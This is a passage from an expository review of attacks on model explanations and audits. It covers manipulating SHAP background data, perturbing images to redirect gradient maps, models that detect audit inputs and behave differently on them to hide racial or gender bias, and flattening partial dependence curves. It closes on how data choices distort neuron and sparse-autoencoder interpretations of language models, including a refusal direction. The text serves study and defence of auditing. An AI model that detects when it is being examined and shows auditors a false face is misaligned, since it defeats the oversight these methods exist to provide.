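More features can also make alterations easier to detect. Laberge and colleagues tried Baniecki and Biecek's 2022 genetic attack on the background data for SHAP. On the Marketing and Communities datasets, which have 20 and 98 features, the auditor's output tests soon flagged the altered data. On Adult, the tests flagged the data less often, but the attack reduced the attribution to gender by at most about 15%, even after two and a half hours. They suspect that altering many features produces unrealistic records, for which the model's outputs are unpredictable.

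The comparison favours selecting real records, partly because the genetic attack did not try to keep the altered data close to the original. Baniecki, Kretowicz and Biecek assumed an auditor with no access to the original data, while Laberge and colleagues' auditor has all the original outputs. Selection still has an advantage for a dishonest company because every record it sends is real. Checking individual records against their source would not expose the selection, whereas a single check could expose an altered record.

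### How far feature effect curves move in practice

Baniecki and different co-authors measured the effect of altered data more systematically in the 2024 study that gave the total variation bound on partial dependence. The bound can be halved for a model that outputs a probability, because subtracting ½ from every output leaves the difference between the old and new curves unchanged but reduces the largest absolute output from 1 to ½. A point on the curve can therefore move by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of the other features. If that distance is 0.1, each average prediction on the curve can change by at most 10 percentage points.

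Baniecki and colleagues then attacked neural networks trained on three datasets, using both random noise and a genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm could change the curves drastically in most cases on Pima, a dataset of 768 patients used to predict diabetes, but it changed them little on a simulated dataset of 5,000 records. The simulated data have 20 features and Pima has 9, so the number of inputs alone does not determine how vulnerable a curve is.

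The study also compared partial dependence with a conditional curve, which averages predictions only over records with similar values of the explained feature. Partial dependence was more robust on average. One likely reason is that the conditional curve averages over fewer records at each point, so each altered record has more influence. For ALE curves, Baniecki and colleagues prove a bound on the change in the curve. The bound grows from left to right because the curve accumulates slopes, and so any changes in them.

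The distance estimates are prone to error, and the genetic algorithm may not find the worst possible alteration. Failing to move a curve on the simulated data therefore doesn't prove that the curve is safe.

### Changing the one input being explained

The reference distribution of a gradient explanation is a single point, the input being explained. There is no background data to select or alter, so an attacker who leaves the model unchanged can steer the explanation only by changing that input. Because nothing is averaged, the attacker can produce the explanation of any permitted input, and no others. With images, the attacker can choose among a vast number of inputs that a person could not tell from the original.

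Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested such attacks on 512 photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection. They changed each pixel value by at most a small amount and required the predicted label to stay the same. For a picture of a truck, they moved the region that the explanation marked as important from the truck to a cloud above it. The attacks also worked on two methods that use a baseline, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, though integrated gradients was the hardest to manipulate.

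Random noise alone, changing each pixel by at most 8, left fewer than 30% of the 1,000 most important pixels in the top 1,000. This partly reflects how unstable rankings of individual pixels are, since the noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. The deliberate attacks moved the whole highlighted area, which is better evidence that a person would draw the wrong conclusion.

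Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, went further and altered images to produce explanations they had chosen. In one example, they changed a picture of a dog so slightly that it looked the same, yet its explanation closely matched that of a cat picture. They tested six explanation methods on 100 images each. The predicted class never changed, and the model's outputs as a whole typically changed by only about 0.001. Newer models have since replaced the image classifiers used in both papers, but the mathematical reason the attacks work does not depend on those particular networks.

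All inputs with the same output lie on a contour of the model, like places at the same height on a map, and the gradient is perpendicular to the contour. In the loan example, the refused applicant has wages of 30 and savings of 20, and her gradient is 1 for wages and 1.5 for savings. An applicant with wages of 20 and savings of 30 gets the same score, but the gradient there is 1.5 for wages and 1 for savings, so wages replace savings as the more influential feature. The bank's contour curves gently, so this reversal requires a change of 10,000 euros in each feature. On a contour a hundred times more sharply curved, a change of 100 euros in each would be enough.

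Ghorbani and colleagues express this with the Hessian, H, the matrix of the model's second derivatives. If the input changes by a small amount δ,

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ Hδ

For a linear model, H is zero and the gradient never changes, but for a curved model many tiny changes to the input can add up. They illustrate this with a model that passes a weighted sum of the pixels, wᵀx, through a curved function g. Changing every pixel by ε, up or down to match the sign of its weight, increases the sum by ε times the total of the absolute weights. If the weights are equal in size and their squares add up to 1, that total is the square root of the number of inputs, or about 388 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

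This simple model explains why the number of inputs matters, but not how an attack can shift importance from a truck to a cloud. Its gradient is always w multiplied by a single number, so each pixel's share of the total importance is fixed. These shares can change only in a model that combines several different weighted sums, as real networks do. In such networks, the input change that most affects the explanation can also differ in direction from the one that most affects the output, so an attacker can alter the explanation while barely changing the prediction.

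Dombrowski and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of manipulation. Let n(x) be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let p and q be two inputs on the same contour. Then

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| × d(p, q)

where λ_max is the sharpest curvature of the contour in the region around p, and d(p, q) is the length of the shortest path between the inputs along the contour. If the contour is strongly curved, that path can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two nearly identical images can have very different explanations.

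Many networks are built from ReLU units, which return zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. Their contours consist of flat pieces joined at sharp corners, where the curvature is infinite. Dombrowski and colleagues suggest calculating the explanation on a copy of the network in which a smooth function replaces each ReLU:

log(1 + exp(βx)) / β

A smaller β rounds the corners more and lowers the limit on how much the explanation can change. In their experiments, reducing β restored the original explanations of manipulated images. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanations were much less successful, though smoothing did not stop them entirely.

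For a one-layer network, they prove that this smoothing is equivalent to averaging the gradient over randomly perturbed copies of the input. SmoothGrad calculates such an average directly, typically from 10 to 50 copies. Because it averages over nearby inputs, a small change to the original input affects the result less.

Smoothed explanations are more stable, but they describe the original network somewhat less accurately. Ghorbani and colleagues point out that a gradient map correctly describes the network's sensitivity both before and after an attack, and that the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile. Smoothing the explanation hides some of that fragility without removing it from the network that makes the predictions.

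## Attacks that change the model on inputs the data do not contain

A company that gives an auditor complete and honest data can still control the explanations by changing its model. Many explanation methods evaluate the model on inputs that the data do not contain, where its outputs affect no real customer. The company can choose those outputs to produce the explanation it wants.

The methods produce off-data inputs because they change features separately, while real features are related. Suppose a car insurer sets prices using drivers' ages and how long they have held a licence. Its three customers are 20, 50 and 80 years old and have held licences for 2, 30 and 60 years, respectively. To calculate partial dependence at age 20, an analyst sets everyone's age to 20 and leaves the licence years unchanged. Two of the resulting inputs are impossible, because they describe 20-year-olds who have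 held licences for 30 and 60 years. Calculating the curve at all three ages requires nine inputs, only three of which match real customers.

Marginal sampling for Shapley values creates the same mixtures, and LIME's independent random noise also breaks the relationship between the features.

### A model with two behaviours

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, turned this into an attack. In their scenario, a company wants to use a biased model f, and a regulator can run the model on any input and explain it with LIME or SHAP. The company builds a combined model e from f and a harmless model ψ:

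e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

The model makes biased decisions about real people, but the explanation mostly describes ψ. To tell real inputs from artificial ones, the company perturbs its own records as LIME or SHAP would, labels the results as artificial, and trains an ordinary classifier to separate them from the originals. When Slack and colleagues compressed the COMPAS data to two dimensions, LIME's artificial records were distributed very differently from the real ones, which suggests that the two are easy to separate.

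In tests of the attack on COMPAS and Communities and Crime, the biased model f used only race, and the harmless model used one or two invented features unrelated to race. For German Credit, f used only gender, and the harmless model used the loan rate as a percentage of income. The table gives results for the 10% of records held back from training.

| Result | COMPAS | Communities and Crime | German Credit |
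|---|---|---|---|
| LIME ranks the harmless feature first | 100% | 100% | 91% |
| SHAP no longer ranks the sensitive feature first (one harmless feature) | 84% | 100% | 85% |
| SHAP no longer ranks the sensitive feature first (two harmless features) | 67% | 71% | Not tested |
| Combined model agrees with the biased one (LIME attack) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Combined model agrees with the biased one (SHAP attack) | 91% | 75% | 80% |

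For one COMPAS defendant, LIME's coefficient on race went from −0.42 to zero, and the coefficient on an invented feature went from zero to 0.42.

To fool SHAP on Communities and Crime, the combined model had to disagree with the biased one on a quarter of real communities (last row of the table), so the company would have given up some of the discrimination it was trying to hide. The German Credit figures are imprecise because the test set had only about 100 applicants.

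### Why LIME was easier to fool

LIME fits its line to many perturbed inputs. At most one of them is the defendant's record, so the prediction for that record has almost no effect on the coefficients. If the classifier detects the perturbed inputs and uses the harmless model on them, the line describes the harmless model.

SHAP attributions must add up to the difference between the real prediction and the background average. Suppose the biased model returns 1 for black defendants and 0 for white ones, and the harmless model returns the value of an invented feature. SHAP compares a black defendant with a white one who differs in race and nine other features, and the invented feature is 0 for both. If the classifier recognises every mixture of their features as artificial, the harmless model scores all the mixtures 0. As the black defendant's features replace the white defendant's, the score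 rises from 0 to 1 only when all ten are in place, regardless of their order. The Shapley value therefore gives each of the ten features 0.1 and the invented feature 0.

Race no longer stands out in this example, but the harmless feature has not replaced it. If the classifier also misses a few mixtures that include the defendant's race, race can rank first again. Slack and colleagues likewise blame the sum rule for the weaker results with two harmless features, because the rule tends to spread the attributions when no single feature accounts for the prediction.

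LIME's artificial inputs may also be easier to recognize than SHAP's. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, point out that random noise can produce an age of 34.7 in a dataset where every age is a whole number. A classifier can detect such a value without learning how the features are related. SHAP takes its replacement values from the background data, so such values are less common.

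Slack and colleagues varied the classifier's accuracy on COMPAS, measured by the F1 score, which combines the share of artificial inputs that are flagged with the share of flagged inputs that are artificial. The attack on LIME needed an F1 score above about 0.8, but then worked very well. The attack on SHAP began to have an effect at about 0.45 and improved gradually, hiding race completely only when the classifier was very accurate.

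Changing the explainer's settings gave little protection. The attack on LIME worked equally well with much narrower or somewhat wider neighbourhoods. The attack on SHAP, designed for a background of 10 cluster centres, also worked with 5 or 15. However, models built to fool LIME did not fool SHAP, and models built to fool SHAP had mixed success against LIME.

### Flattening a partial dependence curve

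Xin and colleagues extended the attack to partial dependence, partly because regulators use it. In a white paper, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body for US state insurance regulators, expects insurers that set rates with tree-based models to provide plots of how each variable affects the prediction.

Suppose the car insurer charges its three customers 900, 500 and 700 euros, and its model uses only age. This model's partial dependence curve for age takes the same three values. The insurer can make age appear irrelevant by changing the prices for the six combinations of age and licence years that none of its customers has, so that the curve is flat at 700, the average price.

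| Licence held for | Price at age 20 | Price at age 50 | Price at age 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 900 | 800 | 700 |
| 30 years | 600 | 500 | 700 |
| 60 years | 600 | 800 | 700 |
| Average (the curve) | 700 | 700 | 700 |

The real customers are on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and they pay the same as before. In general, let t be the wanted height of the curve at some age, λ the share of inputs at that age that are off-data, and ρ the average output for the rest. The company gives every off-data input the output

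[t − (1 − λ)ρ] / λ

At age 20, two thirds of the inputs are off-data, so the formula gives (700 − 300) / (2/3) = 600. If only a tenth were off-data, it would give −1,100, a negative price that would be easy to notice. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that these compensating outputs can fall outside the expected range. The attack also requires the feature to be related to others, because independent features produce few or no off-data inputs.

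The attack does not require strong correlations between features. Xin and colleagues first attacked a model of claim frequency trained on about 100,000 motor insurance policies, in which the driver's age had a correlation of 0.92 with another feature. One combined model substantially flattened the curves for both age and vehicle value. They also flattened the curves for age and race on COMPAS, where the strongest correlation between age and another feature was only −0.58. In a simulation with six features and pairwise correlations of 0.3, the attack roughly flattened the curve of a feature that mattered and gave an upward slope to one that had no effect on the outcome. About 92% of real inputs kept their original predictions. The attack also raised the permutation importance of the irrelevant feature and reduced that of the other, because shuffling a column also creates off-data inputs.

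In these experiments, Xin and colleagues trained the classifier on artificial records made only from values that occur in the data, so it could not rely on odd values such as an age of 34.7 to recognize them. If the company sets the classifier to treat more inputs as artificial, it generally gets closer to the curve it wants but changes more of its real predictions.

An auditor can check for the attack by plotting a separate curve for each person instead of only the average. Without the attack, every row of the table would be 900, 500, 700, but with it the rows differ, and the 50-year-old's price falls to 500 only at her real age. Xin and colleagues found that plotting all the curves exposed the attack on COMPAS, but that plotting the 10th and 90th percentiles instead revealed much less. They also warn that a company might be able to make the anomalies less visible.

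### Gradient components that the data leave free

A gradient depends on how the output would change in directions where there are no data, even though it doesn't depend on distant artificial inputs. Suppose every driver gets her licence at exactly 18. Real drivers then lie on a line, because each extra year of age comes with an extra year of holding a licence. If the price rises by 10 euros a year along this line, the two components of the gradient must add up to 10. They could be 10 for age and 0 for the licence, or 0 and 10, or 510 and −500. Models with these three gradients can all charge any given real driver the same price.

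In general, the data may lie on a surface with d dimensions in a space of D features. The model's outputs on the data fix the d components of the gradient that point along the surface and leave the other D − d free. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* proves that a company can set the free components to anything it likes. Let u be a position on the surface and v₁, v₂ and so on the distances from it in each of the D − d other directions. Near any point of the surface, the company can define

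F(u, v) = f(u) + Σ hᵢ(u) vᵢ

Every vᵢ is zero on the surface, and F equals the original model f there. The derivative of F in direction i is hᵢ(u), which the company chooses. The proof then joins these local definitions into one smooth function.

The main theorem bounds the error between the new gradient and a target explanation, for data with D features that lie on a d-dimensional surface. It rescales the original gradient and the target so that every component is between −½ and ½. The D − d free components match the target exactly, and each of the d fixed components has a squared error of at most 1, so the mean squared error is at most d/D. With 1,000 features and a 10-dimensional surface, the bound is 0.01.

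This bound is less informative for a target that highlights only a few features. If the target is ½ for one feature and zero for the rest, an explanation of all zeros has a mean squared error of 1/(4D), which is below d/D, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the new explanation will highlight that feature.

The paper also gives the example of a bank whose lending model has a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank adds a feature for taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income, so 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant. Adding 1,000 times this quantity to the model changes no applicant's score, but the weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes. A chart of the weights would suggest that only the financial features matter. An auditor who checked only the weight on gender would still find 0.9, because taxes are redundant with income and not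 with gender. If the data also contained a column that duplicated gender, such as the applicant's title (Mr. or Ms.), the bank could move the 0.9 weight to that column.

The experiments used three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (clothing) and CIFAR10 (animals and vehicles). The researchers trained a copy of each classifier to give nearly the same outputs as the original while producing explanations shaped like the number 42. On images not used in training, the explanations' structural similarity to the target was about 0.8, where 1 means identical. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%. A single manipulated network gave misleading explanations under gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and integrated gradients.

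### Projecting the explanation onto the data

The paper's remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that points along the surface. In the driver example, this gives 5 for age and 5 for the licence, whether the original gradient was (10, 0), (0, 10) or (510, −500). In the lending example, the honest and manipulated weights both become 0.9 for gender, about 0.09 for income and 0.03 for taxes.

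Projection removes the manipulation, but it also removes information about which of two related features the model uses. A driver given the explanation (5, 5) can't tell whether the insurer charges for age or for years with a licence. As with conditional sampling, this loss may be acceptable to an auditor who cares only about outcomes for real people, but not to one who wants to know how the model works.

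The analyst must also estimate the surface. For MNIST and FashionMNIST, the researchers fitted a flat surface through each image's nearest neighbours. For CIFAR10, whose images were too far apart for this method, they trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, and used it to estimate the surface. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They describe estimating the surface as computationally demanding and difficult for larger images such as those in ImageNet.

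A small error in the estimate can leave a large manipulation in place. Suppose the analyst estimates that licence years rise by 0.99 for each year of age instead of 1. Along the estimated line, a gradient of (10, 0) still gives an increase of 10 euros a year, but (510, −500) gives 15 and (5,010, −5,000) gives 60. The company can therefore offset a more accurate estimate with larger free components.

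Projection still worked well in the experiments, where the projected explanations of the original and manipulated networks looked very similar. The researchers also tried to manipulate the projected explanations directly and had much less success than with ordinary ones.

### The same freedom without an attacker

Even when the developer is honest, training leaves the free components essentially random, as *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* notes, and this may be one reason why gradient maps of images look noisy. Two honestly trained networks could therefore make the same predictions for every real input and still have different explanations.

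Attributions can also mislead when every input is realistic, if the reader's question is about different inputs from those in the background. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study questions about how the output would change if one feature changed by up to δ. For example, an applicant with wages of 30,000 euros might ask whether earning up to 5,000 more would raise her score. Her question concerns wages between 30,000 and 35,000, while the background may cover the whole population.

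Their theorems cover every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions obey the sum rule. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Marginal Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties. Shapley values computed with conditional sampling are not linear in this sense when features are correlated, because they can give a non-zero attribution to a feature the model ignores.

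For a model with one feature, completeness alone determines the attribution. Suppose the background contains two people, with wages of 10 and 60 (in thousands), and we compare three possible models.

| Score at wages w | w = 10 | w = 30 | w = 60 | Attribution at w = 30 | Effect of a small rise from 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w | 10 | 30 | 60 | −5 | Raises the score |
| The larger of 60 − w and 20 | 50 | 30 | 20 | −5 | Lowers the score |
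| The larger of 30 and w − 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | −5 | No effect |

The applicant scores 30 under each model, the background average is always 35, and the attribution is always −5. She therefore can't learn from the attribution whether higher wages would help. This doesn't depend on impossible inputs, since the models differ at wages that real people have.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any two behaviours near the applicant and any value of the attribution. They then consider any test that uses the attributions to decide between two behaviours, such as a rising score and a falling one. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct answer among models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the lowest among models with the second. For any complete and linear method,

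specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives exactly 1, so no test based on the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem assumes that at least one background input lies outside the range the question is about. It also assumes that the set of possible models is flexible enough to behave in a chosen way inside that range and be piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

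As the first assumption suggests, choosing a background that matches the question can partly solve the problem. If the background in the example were one person with wages of 25, the attributions under the three models would be +5, −5 and 0, and the applicant could tell the models apart. A gradient can likewise answer a question about a small enough change.

The guarantee concerns the worst case, so attributions might still be useful for typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also consider the average case. For f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution, they calculate that the attribution at x = 1 has the wrong sign between 25% and 50% of the time if the background inputs average zero and their nth powers average between ½ and 1. But the error rate depends heavily on the background. If every background input is 0.8 and n is 2, the sign is wrong only about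 2% of the time.

They also tested trained networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test examples. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded the network's response. Then they checked whether the attributions could predict whether raising the feature increased the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

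The image results are weaker evidence about how people use explanations, because each test concerned a single pixel, while people usually look at whole regions. The tabular results are more troubling, because banks and insurers would apply SHAP to tables of personal data.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions by running the model on the relevant inputs. They estimate that an auditor would need about 20,000 evaluations to find out whether a model responds to any of ten features, assuming a limit on how quickly the output can change. More than 90% of the time, this test would detect a model whose output changes by 1% when the features change by 5%, and it would raise no false alarms. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so the method suits specific questions better than a general search.

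### When an explanation narrows down the possible models

A person who can't answer one question from an explanation might still learn something else from it. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, examine whether an explanation for one input gives any substantial information about the model. They start with a set of functions that the model might be, given what is already known about it. Learning the prediction for that input rules out some of these functions, and learning the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the set of functions that remains is less flexible than the set that fitted the prediction alone.

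Rademacher complexity measures the flexibility of a set of functions by how closely the best function in the set can match random labels. Each of n random inputs is labeled +1 or −1 at random, and the closeness of the best match is averaged over many repetitions. By this measure, an explanation is not informative if it rules out a few functions but the rest can match random labels just as well.

The table summarizes their main results. An anchor is a rule, such as wages above 40 and savings above 10, together with the share of people meeting it who get the same decision as the person whose decision is being explained.

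| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any differentiable function, or any polynomial | Linear, or a function whose gradient is limited in size and in how fast it changes |
| SHAP (marginal) | Any decision tree | A decision tree of limited depth |
| Anchor | Any decision tree | A decision tree of limited depth |
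| Counterfactual | Any differentiable function | A function whose output changes at a limited rate |

The prediction and gradient at one point determine a linear model everywhere. But if a model can have tiny ripples, like x + 0.01 cos(100x), its gradient at a point may describe only the ripple there. Limiting the gradient's size isn't enough to make it informative, because the gradient could still change abruptly just beyond the point.

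SHAP depends on a larger part of the input space, but Günther and colleagues show that this doesn't help if the model could be a tree of any depth. A person's marginal attributions depend only on the model's average output and on its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with her. A deep enough tree can fit any other inputs separately without affecting the attributions. The same is true of additive models built from deep trees, even though SHAP correctly recovers each feature's contribution to the person's prediction in such models.

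They also connect this problem to off-data inputs. Suppose an insurer's model has one output for each combination of young or old driver and new or long-held licence, but the data contain only young drivers with new licences and old drivers with long-held ones, in equal numbers. The outputs are limited to the range from −1 to 1. They are 0.2 for the young drivers and −0.2 for the old ones, so they average zero. Let b be the output for a young driver with a long-held licence and c the output for an old driver with a new one. The Shapley value of age for a real young driver is

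0.1 + (b − c)/4

Since b and c affect no real driver, this attribution can be anything from −0.4 to 0.6. In this example, the explanation provides no information about real predictions beyond the prediction itself. Günther and colleagues prove the same for finer grids when the data lie on the diagonal and the average output is known to be zero. If the data cover every cell of a known grid, SHAP becomes informative.

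The positive results for SHAP are limited. In the proofs for known grids and shallow trees, the useful information comes from the sum rule, which reveals the model's average output. An auditor who can run the model could calculate that average directly. The proof for grids also requires n to be at least one less than the number of cells, or almost ten billion for ten features with ten divisions each. An explanation can also be informative without answering the applicant's question. Knowing the average score rules out some models, but it doesn't tell her whether higher wages would help.

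The negative results depend on the analyst assuming little about the model. If a developer discloses that trees are limited to a depth of three, the set of possible models becomes much smaller. Training also tends to produce some functions more often than others, but the analysis takes this into account only if the analyst can describe those functions in advance, which is difficult for large neural networks. Günther and colleagues conclude that current local explanations are meaningless unless the developer also provides assurances about the model or the explanation. This seems too strong for models that are simple in practice, but it is reasonable for an auditor who has no reason to trust the developer.

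One assurance Günther and colleagues propose is that the explanation is stable around the person. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that her score rises by 1 point per extra thousand euros in wages, and guarantees that, within 2,000 euros of her current wages, this rate changes by at most 0.1 for each thousand euros her wages change. Earning 2,000 euros more would then raise her score by between 1.8 and 2.2 points. Günther and colleagues prove that, if the size of the gradient is limited, such a guarantee for all the features makes a gradient explanation informative, even when the model could otherwise be any differentiable function. To give this guarantee, the bank would have to check the model's behaviour throughout that neighbourhood, including on any off-data inputs it contains.

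## The same dependence in explanations of language model components

The methods in earlier sections treat a model as a function from inputs to outputs. Researchers also try to explain the parts inside language models, which are neural networks that predict words in a text. These networks split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, in each layer, represent every token as a list of numbers called activations. Each position in the list is often called a neuron. To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers run the model on a collection of texts and look for the ones that activate the neuron most. The collection is a reference distribution, and changing it can change the meaning researchers assign to the neuron.

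Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, built this choice into a method for explaining image classifiers. They cut the network into two functions, one that computes a layer's activations z from the input x, and another, g, that computes the output from z. The influence of neuron j is the average rate at which the output changes with its activation:

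influence of j = E[∂g/∂zⱼ], with x drawn from P

P is called the distribution of interest. If P is a single image, the influence helps explain one decision. If P covers all pictures of cats, the influence shows which neurons matter for recognizing cats in general. Because the influence is an average of pointwise values, anyone who can reweight the images can manipulate it, just as they can a marginal Shapley value.

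Leino and colleagues also found that a neuron can be very active without contributing much to the output. A classifier built from the neurons with the most influence on the output for chainsaw images recognized 71% of such images, compared with 21% for a classifier built from the most active neurons and 14% for the full network.

### Neurons and the texts that activate them most

Researchers often describe a language model's neurons by their activations. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives a language model the 20 text sequences that activate a neuron most strongly and asks it to summarize the concept in fewer than ten words. The summary is a phrase rather than a list of numbers, but it is still a statistic of a function.

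Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tested whether such descriptions hold for other texts in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They ran BERT, an early language model from Google, on 624,712 sentences from four datasets: questions from Quora, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. BERT's final layer represents each sentence as 768 numbers, and the researchers treated each number as a neuron.

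On the Quora data, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about the meaning of songs. In the question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In the novels, the top sentences described characters taking out an object such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each dataset alone suggested a clear meaning for the neuron, but the three meanings have little in common.

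To see how common this was, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether each set held a neuron's top sentences or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the randomly drawn sets. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. The researchers also ranked sentences along random directions, which are arbitrary weighted sums of the 768 numbers. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the sets of top sentences for these directions. A clear pattern among the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a specific role.

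Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in activation space. Sentences with similar content get similar activations, so the ones furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The four datasets also occupy largely separate regions of the space, so the furthest sentences differ between datasets.

The annotators examined only 25 sets for neurons, and BERT is far smaller than current language models. A literature search found no similar test on a current model, so the size of the effect in those models is unclear.

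### Directions that represent concepts

A concept may correspond to a direction in the activation space rather than to one neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for such directions by sorting sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checking whether a word became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. In any single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, against 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed the pattern in all four datasets, so most of the directions that looked meaningful in one dataset did not have a general meaning. But 1.9% is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so the researchers conclude that some directions do.

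Another way to find a concept's direction is to average the activations over texts with the concept, average them over texts without it, and subtract. The two sets of texts then define the concept. Researchers have used this method to find a "refusal direction", the difference between a chat model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. If the harmful requests were also longer than the harmless ones, the direction would partly represent length.

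The same problem affects explanations that relate an image classifier's predictions to labelled concepts such as "grass" or "wheel". In 2023, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues reported in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* that using labelled datasets from different sources could produce very different explanations of the same model.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Since one neuron can respond to several unrelated concepts, many researchers now study features that they extract with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small network that rewrites a list of activations x as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and then reconstructs x from those features:

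features = σ(W₁x + b₁)
reconstruction = W₂ × features + b₂

Here σ is a function that sets many of the features to zero. Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make the average reconstruction error small while keeping few features active. Researchers then describe each feature from the texts that activate it most, as they would a neuron. The choice of texts therefore affects both which features exist and what they appear to mean.

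How often a concept appears in the training text affects whether an SAE learns a feature for it. Suppose a feature for harmful requests would reduce the squared error by 1 on every token where it is relevant. If those tokens are 1 in 100,000 in web text and 1 in 1,000 in chat logs, the feature reduces the average error 100 times as much on the chat logs. Since an SAE has a fixed number of features, one trained on web text may learn a feature for a more common concept instead.

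The amount of text also matters. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the activations of three language models, using between 5 million and 500 million tokens of the same web text. They matched each feature from a smaller run to one from the 500-million-token run, by input weights and by output weights. They counted a feature as recovered if both matches gave the same feature in the larger run and both had a cosine similarity above 0.7, where 1 means the same direction. The table shows the share of features recovered for Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, with two types of SAE.

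| Training tokens | BatchTopK SAE | ReLU SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

The smaller runs often reconstructed the activations almost as well as the largest one, so good reconstruction does not show that two SAEs have learned the same features. In one moderately similar pair, the feature from the 5-million-token run responded to medical words, and its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code.

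Some of this disagreement may come from the seed, the random numbers that training starts from, rather than from the data. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose changed only the seed. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. Any claim that a dataset changed the features therefore needs a comparison between seeds on the same data.

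The disagreement may also matter less than the percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that change with the seed have little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions. These features lie in regions of the activation space that reappear across runs, so two SAEs may describe the same region with different directions.

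Ghosh and colleagues then kept the number of tokens fixed and changed which activations they trained the SAE on. Random selection left the distribution of activation sizes unchanged. Farthest-point sampling repeatedly adds the activation furthest from those already chosen. With 5 million tokens from Gemma, it raised the average activation size by 29% and shifted the distribution of sizes by a KL divergence of 2.28 bits, or about 1.6 nats, the unit used in earlier sections. SAEs trained this way generally reconstructed the activations less well. But in 79% of the matched comparisons, they scored higher on a test of how well a language model's description of a feature predicts when the feature is active. Features can therefore look easier to interpret because the researchers chose unusual activations for training.

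The text used to train an SAE can affect how reproducible its features are. *FaithfulSAE* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. For Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, the two SAEs shared 29% of their features when trained on text generated by the model itself, but only 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers. Cho and colleagues attribute the difference to how unfamiliar the text is to the model. In most of the other models they tested, SAEs trained on ordinary web text shared at least as many features as those trained on the model's own text. They did not compare the features found in one collection with those found in another.

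The most direct comparison of two text collections is *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a 2024 interim report by Kissane and colleagues. They trained two SAEs on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, with the same settings and 400 million tokens each. One used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used LmSys, a collection of conversations with chatbots. Each SAE reconstructed its own kind of text better than the other did. On chat data, the chat SAE accounted for 81% of the variance and the Pile SAE for 75%. On Pile data, the chat SAE accounted for 74% and the Pile SAE for 81%.

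The difference was greater for the refusal direction. One feature from the chat SAE approximated it better than 32 features from the Pile SAE. The chat SAE's leading feature was active at the end of harmful requests, just before a refusal. The Pile SAE's leading feature was often active at the end of the assistant's answers and had no obvious connection to refusals. An auditor who saw only the Pile SAE could conclude that the model has no clear internal representation of harmful requests.

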